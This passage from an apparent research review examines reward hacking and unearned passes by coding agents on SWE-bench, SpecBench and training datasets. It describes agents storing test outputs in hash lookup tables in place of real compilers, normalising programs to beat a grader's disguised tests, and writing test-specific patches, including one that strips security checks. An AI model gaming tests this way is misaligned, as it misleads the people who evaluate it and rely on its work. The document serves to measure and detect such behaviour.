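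Goel and colleagues then tested how much of the remaining code was necessary. They divided each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, removed one block at a time and reran the benchmark's tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded. On average, they counted 11.3% of the code blocks in an agent's patch as unneeded, compared with 13.6% in developers' patches.

Two models whose patches are almost the same size may differ in how much of their code is unneeded. Claude Sonnet 5 changed 0.86 lines of code for every line the developers changed, and GPT-6.1 Sol changed 0.84. On average, 7.8% of the code blocks in Claude Sonnet 5's patches were unneeded, compared with 11.3% in GPT-6.1 Sol's. The confidence intervals overlap slightly, so this difference is suggestive but not conclusive. The sizes are also totals over all the tasks each model solved, so the models'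 patches may differ in size on any particular task.

Size was also a poor guide to individual blocks. Goel and colleagues looked for blocks outside the functions the developers had changed, assuming that a developer would probably not have written them. They measured how well two signals ranked these blocks above the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The removal test scored 0.718 and block size scored 0.478.

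However, "unneeded" means only that the benchmark's tests don't require the code. Goel and colleagues had a model write extra checks to find out what those tests had missed, then ran the checks on the patched program with and without each unneeded block. Removing the block changed the program's behaviour in 89% of cases. In 35.5% of cases, the developers' fix behaved like the version with the block, which suggests that the block was useful in a way the benchmark's tests didn't cover.

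When Goel and colleagues counted such blocks as needed, agents went from having 2.3 points less unneeded code than developers to having 4.5 points more. But this standard favours developers because it uses their fix as the reference. Any block in a developer's patch that affects behaviour counts as needed, while a block in an agent's patch counts only if it matches the developers' fix. When any change in behaviour was enough for both groups, agents again had less unneeded code, by 0.8 points. These results don't settle whether agents or developers write more unneeded code.

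In the same study, Goel and colleagues used a tool to shorten 2,495 successful patches by removing every code block that neither the agent's own tests nor the project's existing tests required. This removed 67% of the unneeded code, but only 89.1% of the shortened patches still passed the benchmark's tests. The rest had become overfitting patches. Most of the code removed by mistake handled behaviour that the available tests never exercised.

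### Training models to make small edits

Training on test results alone can make patches longer. Zhan and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO to repair programs that each contained a one-line bug, and rewarded it only for passing the tests. During training, its average edit grew from 3.94 to 8.28 lines. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) describes the same pattern for Python and for Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. If a model can't find the bug, rewriting more of the program may give it a better chance of passing. These results are evidence against the earlier argument that reinforcement learning favours short programs, at least in tasks where stored answers are not the easiest way to pass.

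The evidence from held-out bugs is more mixed. The trained 4B model edited 13.8 lines on average, slightly fewer than the 15.3 it edited before training. A 9B model also edited fewer lines after training, but a 27B model edited slightly more. Edit precision fell in all three, so a larger share of their edits was unnecessary.

Researchers have tried to correct this by rewarding small edits. Zhan and colleagues tested two versions. EA-GRPO, the method from *QiMeng-PRepair*, subtracts a penalty for the number of edited lines. PreciseCoder instead adds a score that combines edit precision with the share of the bugs repaired.

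| Model | Reward | Pass rate | Lines edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Tests only | 55.1% | 13.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | EA-GRPO | 53.3% | 3.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | PreciseCoder | 55.3% | 3.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Tests only | 63.9% | 11.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | EA-GRPO | 59.3% | 3.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | PreciseCoder | 62.5% | 3.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Tests only | 76.3% | 7.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | EA-GRPO | 77.3% | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PreciseCoder | 79.3% | 2.6 |

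Both the size penalty and PreciseCoder made edits much shorter. The size penalty lowered the pass rates of the two smaller models by 1.8 and 4.6 points but did not lower the largest model's. PreciseCoder's pass rate was close to or above that of training on tests alone at every model size.

Zhan and colleagues attribute the penalty's harmful effect to the weak link between edit size and success. They sampled 16 attempts at each task and found that the correlation between making a smaller edit and passing was only 0.13 for the 4B model and 0.14 for the 9B model. Edit size therefore accounts for about 2% of the variation in whether an attempt passes. Because they compared attempts at the same bug, differences in task difficulty can't have produced or hidden the link.

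In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) found that rewarding small edits can improve correctness. They planted bugs in working Python functions and trained Qwen3-4B to repair them. On new types of bug, the model trained only on correctness repaired 73.5%, while the model also rewarded for small edits repaired 78.2% and did about a quarter as much unnecessary editing.

The tasks probably explain much of that gain. The researchers created each bug with a few small changes, so undoing those changes always gave a correct answer. A reward based only on edit size, with no separate credit for correctness, still produced a repair rate of 77.5%. On real Java bugs, the reward for small edits led to smaller edits but barely changed pass rates, which went from 7.4% to 7.0% for the 4B model and from 14.9% to 14.5% for a 14B model.

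Another approach is to shorten a patch after the model has written it. Luo and colleagues trained a separate model, RECAP, to do this on SWE-bench Verified. Across four repair systems, the patches were on average 242% longer than the developers' patches before RECAP shortened them and 4% longer afterward, with no drop in the number of tasks solved. Other ways of shortening the patches reduced the number of tasks solved by between 49 and 217.

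Zhan and colleagues retested RECAP on their own tasks with Qwen3.5-4B and reported a pass rate of 38.1%, far below the 55.1% from GRPO. The gap is only weak evidence that shortening patches lowered the pass rate. The model's pass rate before any training was 36.5%, so most of the gap may reflect the benefit of reinforcement learning.

Rewards for small edits also carry a risk when the tests are weak. For a patch that passes, Zhu and colleagues use the reward

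reward = 0.1 − (edit size of the patch − edit size of the gold patch)

where edit size is roughly the share of the code that changes. Suppose the honest payroll fix is the gold patch and has an edit size of 0.40, while the hack has an edit size of 0.05. Both pass the visible tests. The honest fix earns 0.1 and the hack earns 0.1 − (0.05 − 0.40) = 0.45. In *CROCODIL* (2026), the reward multiplies a score for passing by a score for similarity to the original code, which would also favour the hack. Zhu and colleagues' formula would no longer pay extra for the hack if it penalized only edits larger than the gold patch, but the hack and the honest fix would then earn the same reward.

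## SpecBench: a lookup table against a real compiler

Most of the patches discussed so far change between a few lines and a few hundred. In SpecBench, a benchmark that Zhao and colleagues at Weco AI released in May 2026, coding agents write entire programs. The most extreme hack, a 2,900-line program, scored higher on the visible tests than a genuine program almost three times as long.

### Tests of single features and of combinations

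SpecBench has 30 tasks, whose reference programs range from about 1,500 lines for a JSON parser to about 110,000 for an operating system kernel. For each task the agent gets a written specification, starter code with unfinished functions, and the visible tests. On average, a task has 59 visible tests and 93 hidden ones.

Each visible test covers one feature. For example, in the task to build a SQL database, one test joins two tables, another groups rows, and another filters the groups. A hidden test may combine all three in a single query. The specification requires the program to handle such combinations, and the reference program passes both sets of tests, so Zhao and colleagues argue that the hidden tests add no new requirement. They measure the visible-hidden gap, which is the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate. A program that passes no tests has a gap of 0, so the gap means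 little without the visible pass rate.

Zhao and colleagues tested OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.2-Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode, an open-source agent, running several models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. An outer program asked the agent to improve its code again and again, using one of three search methods:

- Linear search revises the latest version each time and returns the last one.
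- Autoresearch also revises one version at a time but keeps the one with the highest visible score.
- AIDE keeps a tree of versions. At each step it picks a promising one and asks the agent for a new draft, a bug fix or an improvement.

The paper gives a total of 2,046 runs, but its counts for the three agents (596, 516 and 800) add up to 1,912. Its totals for computing time and cost are also higher than the sums for the three agents, so the table probably leaves out a group of runs.

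### The C compiler task

A C compiler translates programs written in C into instructions a processor can run. The reference compiler in SpecBench has about 50,000 lines, and the task has 46 visible tests and 299 hidden ones.

In one AIDE run, Codex wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, Codex instead ran the visible test programs through GCC, a standard C compiler already on the machine, and stored their outputs in a table. The new "compiler" looks up each program it receives by its hash (a short fingerprint) and produces code that prints the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. AIDE chose it over the genuine compiler because its visible score was higher.

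Zhao and colleagues also tested a much larger program, Claude's C Compiler, which can compile the Linux kernel. Agents running Claude Opus 4.6 had written it for a separate project. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents produced it in two weeks for just under $20,000.

| Program | Lines | Visible | Hidden | Visible points per 1,000 lines | Hidden points per 1,000 lines |
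|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 2,900 | 97% | 0% | 33.4 | 0 |
| Earlier genuine compiler | 7,900 | 53% | 43% | 6.7 | 5.4 |
| Claude's C Compiler | 186,000 | 97.8% | 83.3% | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Dividing the visible-test score by length makes the hack look even better. Its raw score is less than twice the earlier compiler's, but its score per line is five times as high.

Hidden points per line correctly rank the lookup table last, but only because it passed no hidden tests. Of the 299 hidden tests, 61 check that the compiler rejects invalid programs. If the table had reported an error for every program it didn't recognize, it would presumably have passed those 61, or 20% of the total. Its score would then have been 7.0 points per 1,000 lines, more than the genuine compiler's 5.4. The plain hidden pass rates, 20% and 43%, would still have ranked the two correctly.

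The per-line score is no better at comparing honest programs. Claude's C Compiler passes almost twice as many hidden tests as the 7,900-line compiler and gets less than a tenth of its score per line. (Carlini gives its length as 100,000 lines, perhaps because Zhao and colleagues measured a later version. With that figure it scores 0.8, which is still far behind.)

This hack is almost twice as long as the reference JSON parser, so a rule that flags short programs would miss it unless it accounted for the task. The hack is 6% as long as the reference compiler, but the honest attempt is only 16% as long, and a cutoff between those two would be hard to choose in advance. Reading the code is much easier, because anyone who opened the file would find stored outputs where a compiler needs a parser.

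The lookup table uses at most 63 lines per visible test (2,900 ÷ 46), so it would take roughly 800 visible tests of the same kind for the table to reach the length of the reference compiler.

### A second lookup table, found during training

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe a more elaborate version of the same hack in *Avalon-M1*. They used reinforcement learning in 147 environments to train a model to work in groups of up to nine agents. In one environment, the agents had to build a C compiler and were given the test programs. The environment also included GCC, which the task needed for other steps.

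The designers had expected lookup tables, so the grader tested each compiler on altered copies of the programs, with different names and spacing. One agent got around this by removing comments and spacing and replacing every name with a placeholder before hashing each program. Its table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best genuine compiler scored 289.

Zarov and colleagues then tried deeper changes, such as writing constants in another form and adding redundant parentheses. After these changes, the table had no match for 98.6% of the programs. The researchers think the only complete fix is to generate new test programs for every build.

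If an evaluator had used the first set of altered programs as hidden tests, the table would have had a gap of about zero. SpecBench's hidden tests are much harder to anticipate because they are different programs with different outputs. How much a hidden test reveals therefore depends on how much it differs from the visible ones, even when both check the same requirement.

Such tables seem uncommon. Zarov and colleagues fixed lookup tables in only 2 environments, compared with 60 that leaked some form of the reference answer. These counts include only the problems their audits found.

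### Larger programs have larger gaps

Zhao and colleagues plotted the gap of every run against the length of the task's reference program, and they report two slightly different slopes. The abstract says that "the gap" grows by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size, while the results section and the figure give about 27 points for the 90th percentile, the level that only one run in ten exceeds. The 27-point slope is the better one to use because the paper specifies what it measures. The average gap also rises with size, but the paper gives no slope for it.

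Program length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the gap (R² = 0.21), but the largest gap rose from 21 points on tasks with reference programs under 10,000 lines to 100 points on those above 25,000. A gap of 21 points, the worst on the short tasks, is therefore not unusual on the long ones.

This is why evaluators should compare gaps only within a size band. SpecBench's short tasks average 5,100 lines and its long ones 45,600. On the fitted line, the difference between these lengths is

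27 × log₁₀(45,600 ÷ 5,100) ≈ 26 points

An agent tested mostly on long tasks could therefore show severe gaps about 26 points larger than the same agent tested on short ones. Giving every agent the same tasks and the same number of attempts at each task avoids this problem.

As with gold patches, the band should depend on the reference program's length. Otherwise, the 2,900-line lookup table would be grouped with short programs such as genuine JSON parsers, even though it was an attempt at one of the benchmark's largest tasks.

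Zhao and colleagues explain the trend this way: as tasks get longer, the number of connections between parts of the program grows much faster than the number of visible tests. Short tasks have 53 visible tests on average and long tasks have 54. That is about 10 tests per 1,000 lines of the reference program for short tasks and 1 for long tasks, so far more of the program goes unchecked in a long task.

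Programming language may explain some of the trend too. Seven of the nine short tasks use Python, while all but one of the long tasks use C, where a single memory error can crash the whole program. Size bands don't remove this difference, so a careful comparison would also match tasks by language.

### Stronger models

Models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had smaller gaps on SpecBench, but even the strongest had one. Nearly all the models passed almost all the visible tests, so the differences in gap size came from the hidden tests.

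Zhao and colleagues conclude that greater capability reduces reward hacking without eliminating it. A simpler explanation is that stronger models write better software. When every model scores close to 100% on the visible tests, the gap is almost exactly the share of hidden tests the model fails, so ranking models by gap is the same as ranking them by hidden score. The trend therefore doesn't show that stronger models are less prone to exploiting tests. The models tested are also old by late 2026, and newer ones may have smaller gaps.

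### Longer search

More search did not reliably close the gap. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and in several settings the worst gaps grew as the search went on. The gap increased after many steps under both linear search and AIDE, while the typical gap under Autoresearch stayed flatter.

No search method was best for every agent. Codex had its highest hidden score with AIDE and its largest gap with Autoresearch, while OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE. Claude Code's gap was between 43 and 48 points with all three methods.

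An earlier version of the study, in Zhao and colleagues' appendix, found a stronger effect. Agents tried to speed up GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The visible score measured the speed of the kernel alone, and the hidden score measured the speed of training a whole model with it. The gap between the two success rates grew from 26.4 points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

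That version defined hacks too broadly, counting any kernel that ran faster on its own but didn't speed up training. If a kernel takes up 2% of the training time, making it twice as fast saves only 1%, and ordinary variation between measurements can hide a saving that small. Some of the kernels counted as hacks were probably genuine improvements to parts of the program that took up little of the training time.

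The same appendix reports a test of whether agents could detect their own hacking by reviewing their search history at certain points. The reviews lowered the hacking rate on kernels from 78.5% to about 60% under two settings and did not lower it under two others. On a set of algorithm problems, one of the settings that had helped with kernels raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

### Richer visible tests

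If agents fail to combine features because no visible test requires it, adding tests that do should help. Zhao and colleagues tried three visible test suites while keeping the hidden tests fixed. The first had only single-feature tests, the second added tests that combine features, and the third added combinations about as difficult as those in the hidden tests.

When the agent could see combined tests, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler task. It barely changed on several other tasks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the added tests help when an agent can do the work but gets no signal that it is needed, and can widen the gap when the combinations are hard to implement. They think the agent struggled to meet conflicting demands on closely connected code in the compiler.

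Neither result is very firm. The SQL task has 11 hidden tests, so each one is worth 9 points, and a drop of 26 points is about three tests. The gap is also an awkward measure here, because changing the visible suite changes the visible pass rate. If the new tests were harder, the gap could shrink without the program improving. The hidden pass rate would measure improvement more directly, because it comes from the same tests in all three conditions.

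### Does the gap measure reward hacking?

Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs, and their findings don't support treating every positive gap as gaming. They sorted the programs into genuine solutions, programs whose features don't work together ("feature isolation"), programs that miss edge cases, and deliberate exploits. Feature isolation was the most common failure, and deliberate exploits were rare.

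In one SQL database, the agent wrote separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups. Each part worked, and the program passed all the visible tests. But the parts had no shared record of which columns a query was using, so when a query joined employees to departments and then grouped the result by a column from the join, the grouping code couldn't find that column. The program passed 35% of the hidden tests. Zhao and colleagues say plainly that this was not deliberate reward hacking, but it still contributes a gap of 65 points.

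Like NIST, *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) defines reward hacking as a failure of the measurement, regardless of the model's intent. The definition still requires three steps: the test setup exposes something useful for scoring, the agent uses it to raise its score, and the score then overstates the agent's ability. The lookup table fits all three. The second step is hard to identify in the SQL database, because the agent built the specified features but failed to connect them.

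Claude's C Compiler is stronger evidence against treating the gap as a measure of hacking. Its gap is 14.5 points, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that reward hacking also affects carefully supervised projects. But they also say that nobody optimized this compiler on SpecBench. Its agents could not have gamed visible tests they never used, so the gap must have another source.

That source consists mostly of the 61 tests with invalid programs. The compiler accepts code that C forbids, such as a function call with too many arguments. According to Zhao and colleagues, its developers had relied on GCC's "torture" tests, which check only that valid programs run correctly. SpecBench's visible tests for this task also seem to check only valid programs. A compiler that handled every valid program correctly and never reported an error would have a gap of about 20 points.

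An honest compiler's gap may be even larger than 14.5 points. Half of the hidden tests (150 of 299) come from the torture suite, which this compiler's developers had already used. Carlini reports that the compiler passes 99% of that suite. Zhao and colleagues describe continuous human supervision, but Carlini says the agents worked without active human intervention.

The gap therefore measures how much the visible score overstates performance on the hidden tests. Stored answers, unconnected features, missed edge cases and untested requirements all add to it. To estimate how much reward hacking there is, an evaluator has to look at how programs passed. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) does this using records of passing attempts, separating confirmed reward hacking from other "unearned passes".

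A drop in the hidden score during a search is better evidence of fitting to the tests than a gap between the two scores alone, although an ordinary bug can also cause a drop. In the compiler run, replacing the genuine program with the table raised the visible score by 44 points and lowered the hidden score by 43. The difficulty of combining features can't explain that drop, because the earlier program had already passed those hidden tests. *AgentSWE* (2026), in which coding agents build or improve other agents, reports a similar pattern. Two DeepSeek models added rules that matched keywords in a task to instructions written for the visible categories. Their visible scores rose by 8.1 and 59.4 points, and their hidden scores each fell by about 15 points.

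A small gap can also be misleading. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two versions of GitHub's Copilot agent to rebuild a data table as a reusable software library. The 222 tests ran on a demonstration app that was supposed to use the library. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agent could run the tests and see their names and results, but not their code.

In 7 of those 12 runs, the agent put at least one major feature, such as sorting or selecting rows, directly into the demonstration app. The library's version of that feature was unused or missing. All seven passed 221 or 222 tests. The six runs without access to the tests produced real libraries, which passed only 148 to 189 tests.

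Ma and colleagues don't call this reward hacking, because the tests were accurate and the app behaved as required. But the task was to build a library, so an agent that left part of it out earned its score without doing the whole task. More hidden tests of the app would not have revealed this, since the app worked. Ma and colleagues confirmed the problem by replacing the library's column-resizing code with code that does nothing. 12 of the 29 resizing tests then failed in a run where the app used the library, but all 29 still passed in a run where GPT-5.5 had copied the feature into the app.

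## An audit of SWE-bench with size-matched controls

Even good hidden tests check only part of what a program does. SWE-bench tasks come with a gold patch, so an evaluator can also run a suspect patch and the gold patch on the same inputs and compare the results. Rajan used this method to measure how many SWE-bench tasks accept a wrong patch. Rajan also tested whether models score higher on tasks with weak tests than on random sets of tasks with similar difficulty and patch size. The audit first appeared in June 2026, and its third version, from November 2026, corrects several of the original results.

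### Asking a model for wrong patches

Rajan took the first 50 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and dropped one whose gold patch failed its own tests in the audit's setup. The other 49 come from two Python projects, Django and the astronomy library Astropy. For each task, a model acting as an attacker received the bug report, the tests that a fix must make pass, and the first 30 lines of the gold patch, labeled as the fix it must not write. It then proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan ran the patches to which the attacker gave a confidence of at least 7 out of 10.

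In an ordinary SWE-bench run, the model doesn't see the tests, so the audit measures what the tests would accept, not how often models cheat.

Each passing patch went through two checks:

1. A text comparison removed copies of the gold patch. It ignored spacing, comments and trivial differences, such as "return None" in place of "return".
2. A differential probe, which is a script that runs two patches on the same inputs and records where their results differ, tested the rest. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote one for each task, with 6 to 12 inputs, and marked the inputs that the bug report describes. Rajan ran each probe twice on the gold patch and discarded any input whose result changed between the runs.

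Rajan calls a task hackable if its tests accept at least one patch that behaves differently from the gold patch on the probe.

In the payroll example, a probe might test ten new pairs of dates. Whenever a holiday fell between the dates, the 3-line hack would give a different answer from the honest 60-line fix. The careless version of that fix would also give a different answer, so a probe can't tell a hack from an honest mistake any better than a hidden test can. This is less of a problem with Rajan's attacker, which was instructed to avoid the real fix.

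The probes follow a method from *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025), which found that 29.6% of passing patches from three systems trying to solve the tasks behaved differently from the gold patch. When the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand, they judged only 28.6% to be certainly wrong. Many of the others were reasonable implementations. "Hackable" in Rajan's sense therefore means that the tests accept behaviour that differs from the gold patch's but is not always wrong.

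### How many tasks accept a wrong patch

Rajan ran Claude Sonnet 4 once as the attacker, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 three times with the gold excerpt and three times without it. Each percentage for Sonnet 5.5 is an average over three runs.

| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input from the bug report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 14 | 11 (22.4%) | 4 (8.2%) |
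| Sonnet 5.5 | 31 to 33 | 28 or 29 (57.8%) | 9 to 12 (21.8%) |
| Sonnet 5.5, no gold excerpt | 22 to 28 | 14 to 18 (32.0%) | 3 to 7 (10.2%) |

The first version of the audit counted all 14 tasks that Sonnet 4 passed (28.6%) and described this rate as a minimum. But on three of those tasks, every passing patch was a copy of the gold patch, so the correct rate for that attacker is 22.4%.

A hackability rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests, so a low rate may only mean that the attacker was weak. Sonnet 5.5's rate hardly changed between runs, but this shows only that the attacker is consistent, and other tasks could give a quite different rate. The 49 tasks are not a random sample of the benchmark, and even if they were, the 95% confidence interval around 22.4% would run from about 13% to 36%.

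The stricter standard in the last column misses some obvious hacks. One Astropy patch works only for a property with the name used in the test and hardcodes the exact text the test expects, yet the probe found no difference on any input from the bug report. The broader standard has the opposite problem, since it counts a patch that differs from the gold patch only for an unusual type annotation that the bug report doesn't mention.

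Rajan also read Sonnet 4's passing patches. Of the 18 that behaved differently from the gold patch, Rajan labeled 11 as genuine hacks and 7 as borderline. The genuine hacks occurred in 8 of the 49 tasks, or 16%, which is probably the most useful estimate for that attacker.

Most of the genuine hacks check for something specific to the test. Some apply the fix only for a particular file name, module or database name and leave the bug in place for everything else. One checks which functions are running and applies the fix only inside two named tests. The borderline patches usually handle the reported case but not related ones. For example, one accepts an empty list where the gold patch accepts any empty collection.

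A smaller check on R2E-Gym, a set of tasks built for training, found 2 to 4 hackable tasks out of 16. The range is wide because Rajan had saved only excerpts of the patches and could not probe them.

### Matching on difficulty and patch size

If weak tests inflate scores, models should do better on hackable tasks. Rajan checked this with the results of 134 public submissions to SWE-bench. On average, the submissions passed 63.5% of the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 hacked in its first run and 25.7% of the other 21. But a bug with a short, simple fix may be easier both to solve and to hack, so the raw difference of 38 points is only weak evidence that weak tests inflate scores.

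The audit controls for this in five steps:

1. It groups the tasks by difficulty, using human estimates of how long an experienced engineer would need for each fix.
2. Within each difficulty group, it subtracts each submission's pass rate on the other tasks from its pass rate on the hackable tasks. Averaged over groups and submissions, the gap is 28.6 points.
3. It sorts the tasks into thirds by the size of the gold patch and draws a random set of 28 tasks with the same mix of difficulty and size as the hackable set. If the hackable set contains six easy tasks with short fixes, so does every random set.
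4. It calculates the gap for the random set as if those 28 tasks were the hackable ones.
5. It repeats the draw 2,000 times and counts how many random sets have a gap of at least 28.6 points.

At most 1 of the 2,000 random sets did. This is strong evidence that the gap does not come from hackable tasks having lower difficulty ratings or shorter gold patches. The control uses the size of the gold patch, not that of the attacker's patch.

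The random sets are necessary because agreement among the submissions is weak evidence. The gap was positive for 130 of the 134 submissions, but all 134 attempted the same 49 tasks. If the hackable tasks were easier for a reason unrelated to hacking, nearly every submission would do better on them.

The first version of the audit made this mistake. It reported that 123 submissions did better on the 14 tasks it had flagged, with a gap of 14.1 points, and took this as a sign that models were passing those tasks with wrong answers. In the third version, Rajan found that 8% of random sets matched on difficulty had a gap at least that large. After Rajan removed the three tasks that the attacker had passed only with the gold patch, the gap fell to 7.6 points, and 25% of random sets had a gap at least that large.

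Adding patch size to the match made little difference to most of the results, probably because harder tasks tend to have larger patches. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the gold patch averages 5 changed lines for fixes rated under 15 minutes, 14 for those rated 15 minutes to an hour, and 50 for those rated one to four hours. Matching on difficulty therefore already removes much of the difference in size.

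Both controls are coarse. Each third of the 49 tasks contains about 16, and the top third may include gold patches of very different lengths. The difficulty ratings are also broad, since 91% of SWE-bench Verified falls into the two easiest groups. Two tasks can have the same rating and similar gold patches while one is much harder for a model than the other.

### Matching on whether the attacker could pass

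An attacker can expose weak tests only if it can write a patch that applies to the code, runs and passes. This is easier on some tasks for reasons unrelated to the quality of their tests, such as a bug confined to one simple function. Ordinary submissions would also succeed more often on those tasks.

Sonnet 5.5 passed 32 of the 49 tasks in its first run, including all 28 hackable ones. When Rajan flagged all 32, hackable or not, the gap was 27.1 points, almost the same as before. Most of the difference in scores therefore seems to depend on whether the attacker could pass a task at all.

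Rajan then drew random sets matched on difficulty and on whether the attacker had passed the task. About 9% of these sets had a gap of at least 28.6 points (p = 0.09), so the first run does not show a clear effect of hackability beyond passability. This test is weak because each random set had to contain 28 of the 32 passable tasks, so the result depends on the four that the attacker passed without producing a patch that behaved differently from the gold patch.

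Pooling the three runs gives the comparison more data. The attacker passed 39 tasks in at least one run, and 29 were hackable in at least two. Those 29 had a gap of 30.9 points, and only 1.4% of matched random sets had a gap that large (p = 0.014). For the 35 tasks that were hackable in at least one run, that share was 1.8%. Rajan describes the effect as real but modest.

Even that may be a little too confident, because the audit reports six p-values for this control, one for each way of choosing the flagged tasks. Multiplying 0.014 by six, a common correction for repeated testing, gives about 0.08. This correction is probably too strict, because the six sets of tasks overlap heavily.

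The results for the stricter definition of a hackable task also count against a large effect. In the first run, 12 tasks accepted a patch that failed on an input from the bug report. If weak tests were the main cause of the higher scores, these tasks should have an especially large gap. Their gap was only 17.3 points, and 29% of random sets matched on passability had a gap at least that large.

The passability control may remove part of the effect it is meant to isolate. The attacker was trying to avoid the correct fix, so it passed mostly on tasks whose tests accepted patches other than the correct fix. Weak tests therefore help make a task passable, and comparing only passable tasks hides their effect. A better control would measure how often models genuinely solve each task, using a stricter check than the benchmark's own tests.

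The gap also doesn't show how the submissions passed, because this part of the audit uses only the recorded passes and failures. Finding out how many of the passing patches were wrong would require comparing them with the gold patches, as Wang and colleagues did for three systems.

### When the attacker writes the correct fix

Without the gold excerpt, Sonnet 5.5 often wrote the fix it was supposed to avoid. Of its 91 passing patches, 28 (31%) matched the gold patch. With the excerpt, which showed it what to avoid, only 6 of 141 did (4%). Sonnet 5.5 sometimes labeled its patch as correct, calling one a "minimal true fix".

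If Rajan had counted every task with a passing patch as hackable, the average rate without the excerpt would have been 49% instead of 32%. The 31% figure may also be too low, since it includes only patches whose text matched and so misses correct patches written differently.

One explanation is that small bugs leave few ways to pass the tests. In one Django task, a login function queries the database even when it has no username. The gold patch adds two lines that make the function return early if the username or password is missing. It is hard to think of a shorter patch that passes the tests, and this one is correct. Bug reports can also suggest the fix. Brand and Denain say this is common in open-source projects, and Sonnet 5.5 named one of its patches "Early return on missing credentials (issue's suggestion)".

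The rival explanation is that the attacker memorized the fixes. SWE-bench's bugs and fixes have been public for years, so the attacker may have seen them in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned other models to find out what they remembered. Two of its examples involve tasks in Rajan's sample. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled the code that the gold patch changes in an Astropy task, including a comment. GPT-5.2, given the task's ID and part of its title, produced the new check for the Django login function.

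OpenAI describes GPT-5.2's answer as the exact gold patch, but the check is in the wrong place. The gold patch runs it after the function looks for the username under an alternative field name. GPT-5.2's version runs it before that step, so it would reject valid logins, for example on sites that identify users by email address. The model seems to have memorized the fix but not all of the surrounding code.

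Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured memorization more broadly. They gave models small parts of each bug report without access to the code, and human experts checked the responses for correct details that the prompt had not revealed. Every model showed evidence of leakage on more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, and recalled part of the patch or the tests on more than 18%. Chen and colleagues also disguised the projects by changing names, file layout and code style but not what the programs did, which lowered pass rates by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The same disguise did not lower pass rates on tasks created after the models' release, so the drop probably comes from the loss of familiar cues rather than added difficulty.

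A model can produce the same short answer as the gold patch from memory or by working it out, so a match alone doesn't show which happened. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by comparing a model with a reference model that has not trained on the same code. In one of the paper's tests, a model trained on a set of Python functions reproduced 1.6% of them almost word for word, while a version from before that training reproduced 1.2%. Most of the matches therefore did not depend on that stage of training, although the earlier version may have seen similar code elsewhere.

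Rajan's attacker has no such reference model. A simple alternative would be to repeat the experiment on bugs fixed after the attacker's training ended. If the attacker still returned the gold patch about as often for fixes of similar size, the better explanation would be that the fixes are short and obvious. If it rarely did, memorization would be the better explanation. Both probably contribute. The gold patch is correct either way, so returning it isn't evidence that the task's tests are weak.

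### Wrong fixes in released training data

Rajan applied the same checks to patches that developers had already used to train a model. The patches came from *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025). Yang and colleagues planted bugs in 128 Python projects and had a language model write a bug report for each. They then collected 5,016 successful repair attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and trained another model, SWE-agent-LM-32B, to imitate them. The tests therefore determined which attempts the model learned from, even though this was not reinforcement learning. The bug reports could also reveal what the tests checked, because Yang and colleagues asked for the reports to include example code based on one of the failing tests.

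Rajan extracted 3,973 patches from these attempts, of which 280 matched the gold patch. Rajan then probed patches that did not match, taking one per task from 12 projects, and got usable results for 873:

- 530 (60.7%) behaved differently from the gold patch on at least one input.
- 169 (19.4%) behaved differently on a case that the bug report describes.
- 60 (6.9%) were wrong fixes, in the judgment of Claude Opus 5.5.

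The gap between 19.4% and 6.9% is large because many differences were harmless. Opus 5.5 judged the differences harmless in 91 of the 169 patches, often because only ordering or formatting differed, and called another 18 patches unclear. In 15 of the harmless cases, the patch followed the bug report more closely than the gold patch did.

Some of the wrong fixes are clearly hacks. One detects the random seeds the test uses and returns answers from a stored table. Others could be honest but incomplete work, such as a patch that loads only 400 of the 589 modules it should. One patch removes security checks from a component that issues login tokens. A model trained on these examples learns from all of them as if they were successful repairs.

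In a second review, done without access to the first, Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed that 56 of the 60 fixes were wrong and flagged 32 more. Rajan therefore gives a range of 6.4% to 10.5%. No person labeled the cases, and Anthropic's models wrote both the probes and the reviews, so the probes and reviews may share mistakes. For 55 of the 60, a model also wrote a test that the gold patch passes and the suspect patch fails. These tests confirm that the patches behave differently, but deciding which behavior is right still takes judgment.

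These rates leave out patches that matched the gold patch. Including them would lower the 6.9% by about half a percentage point if the 12 projects are typical of the rest.

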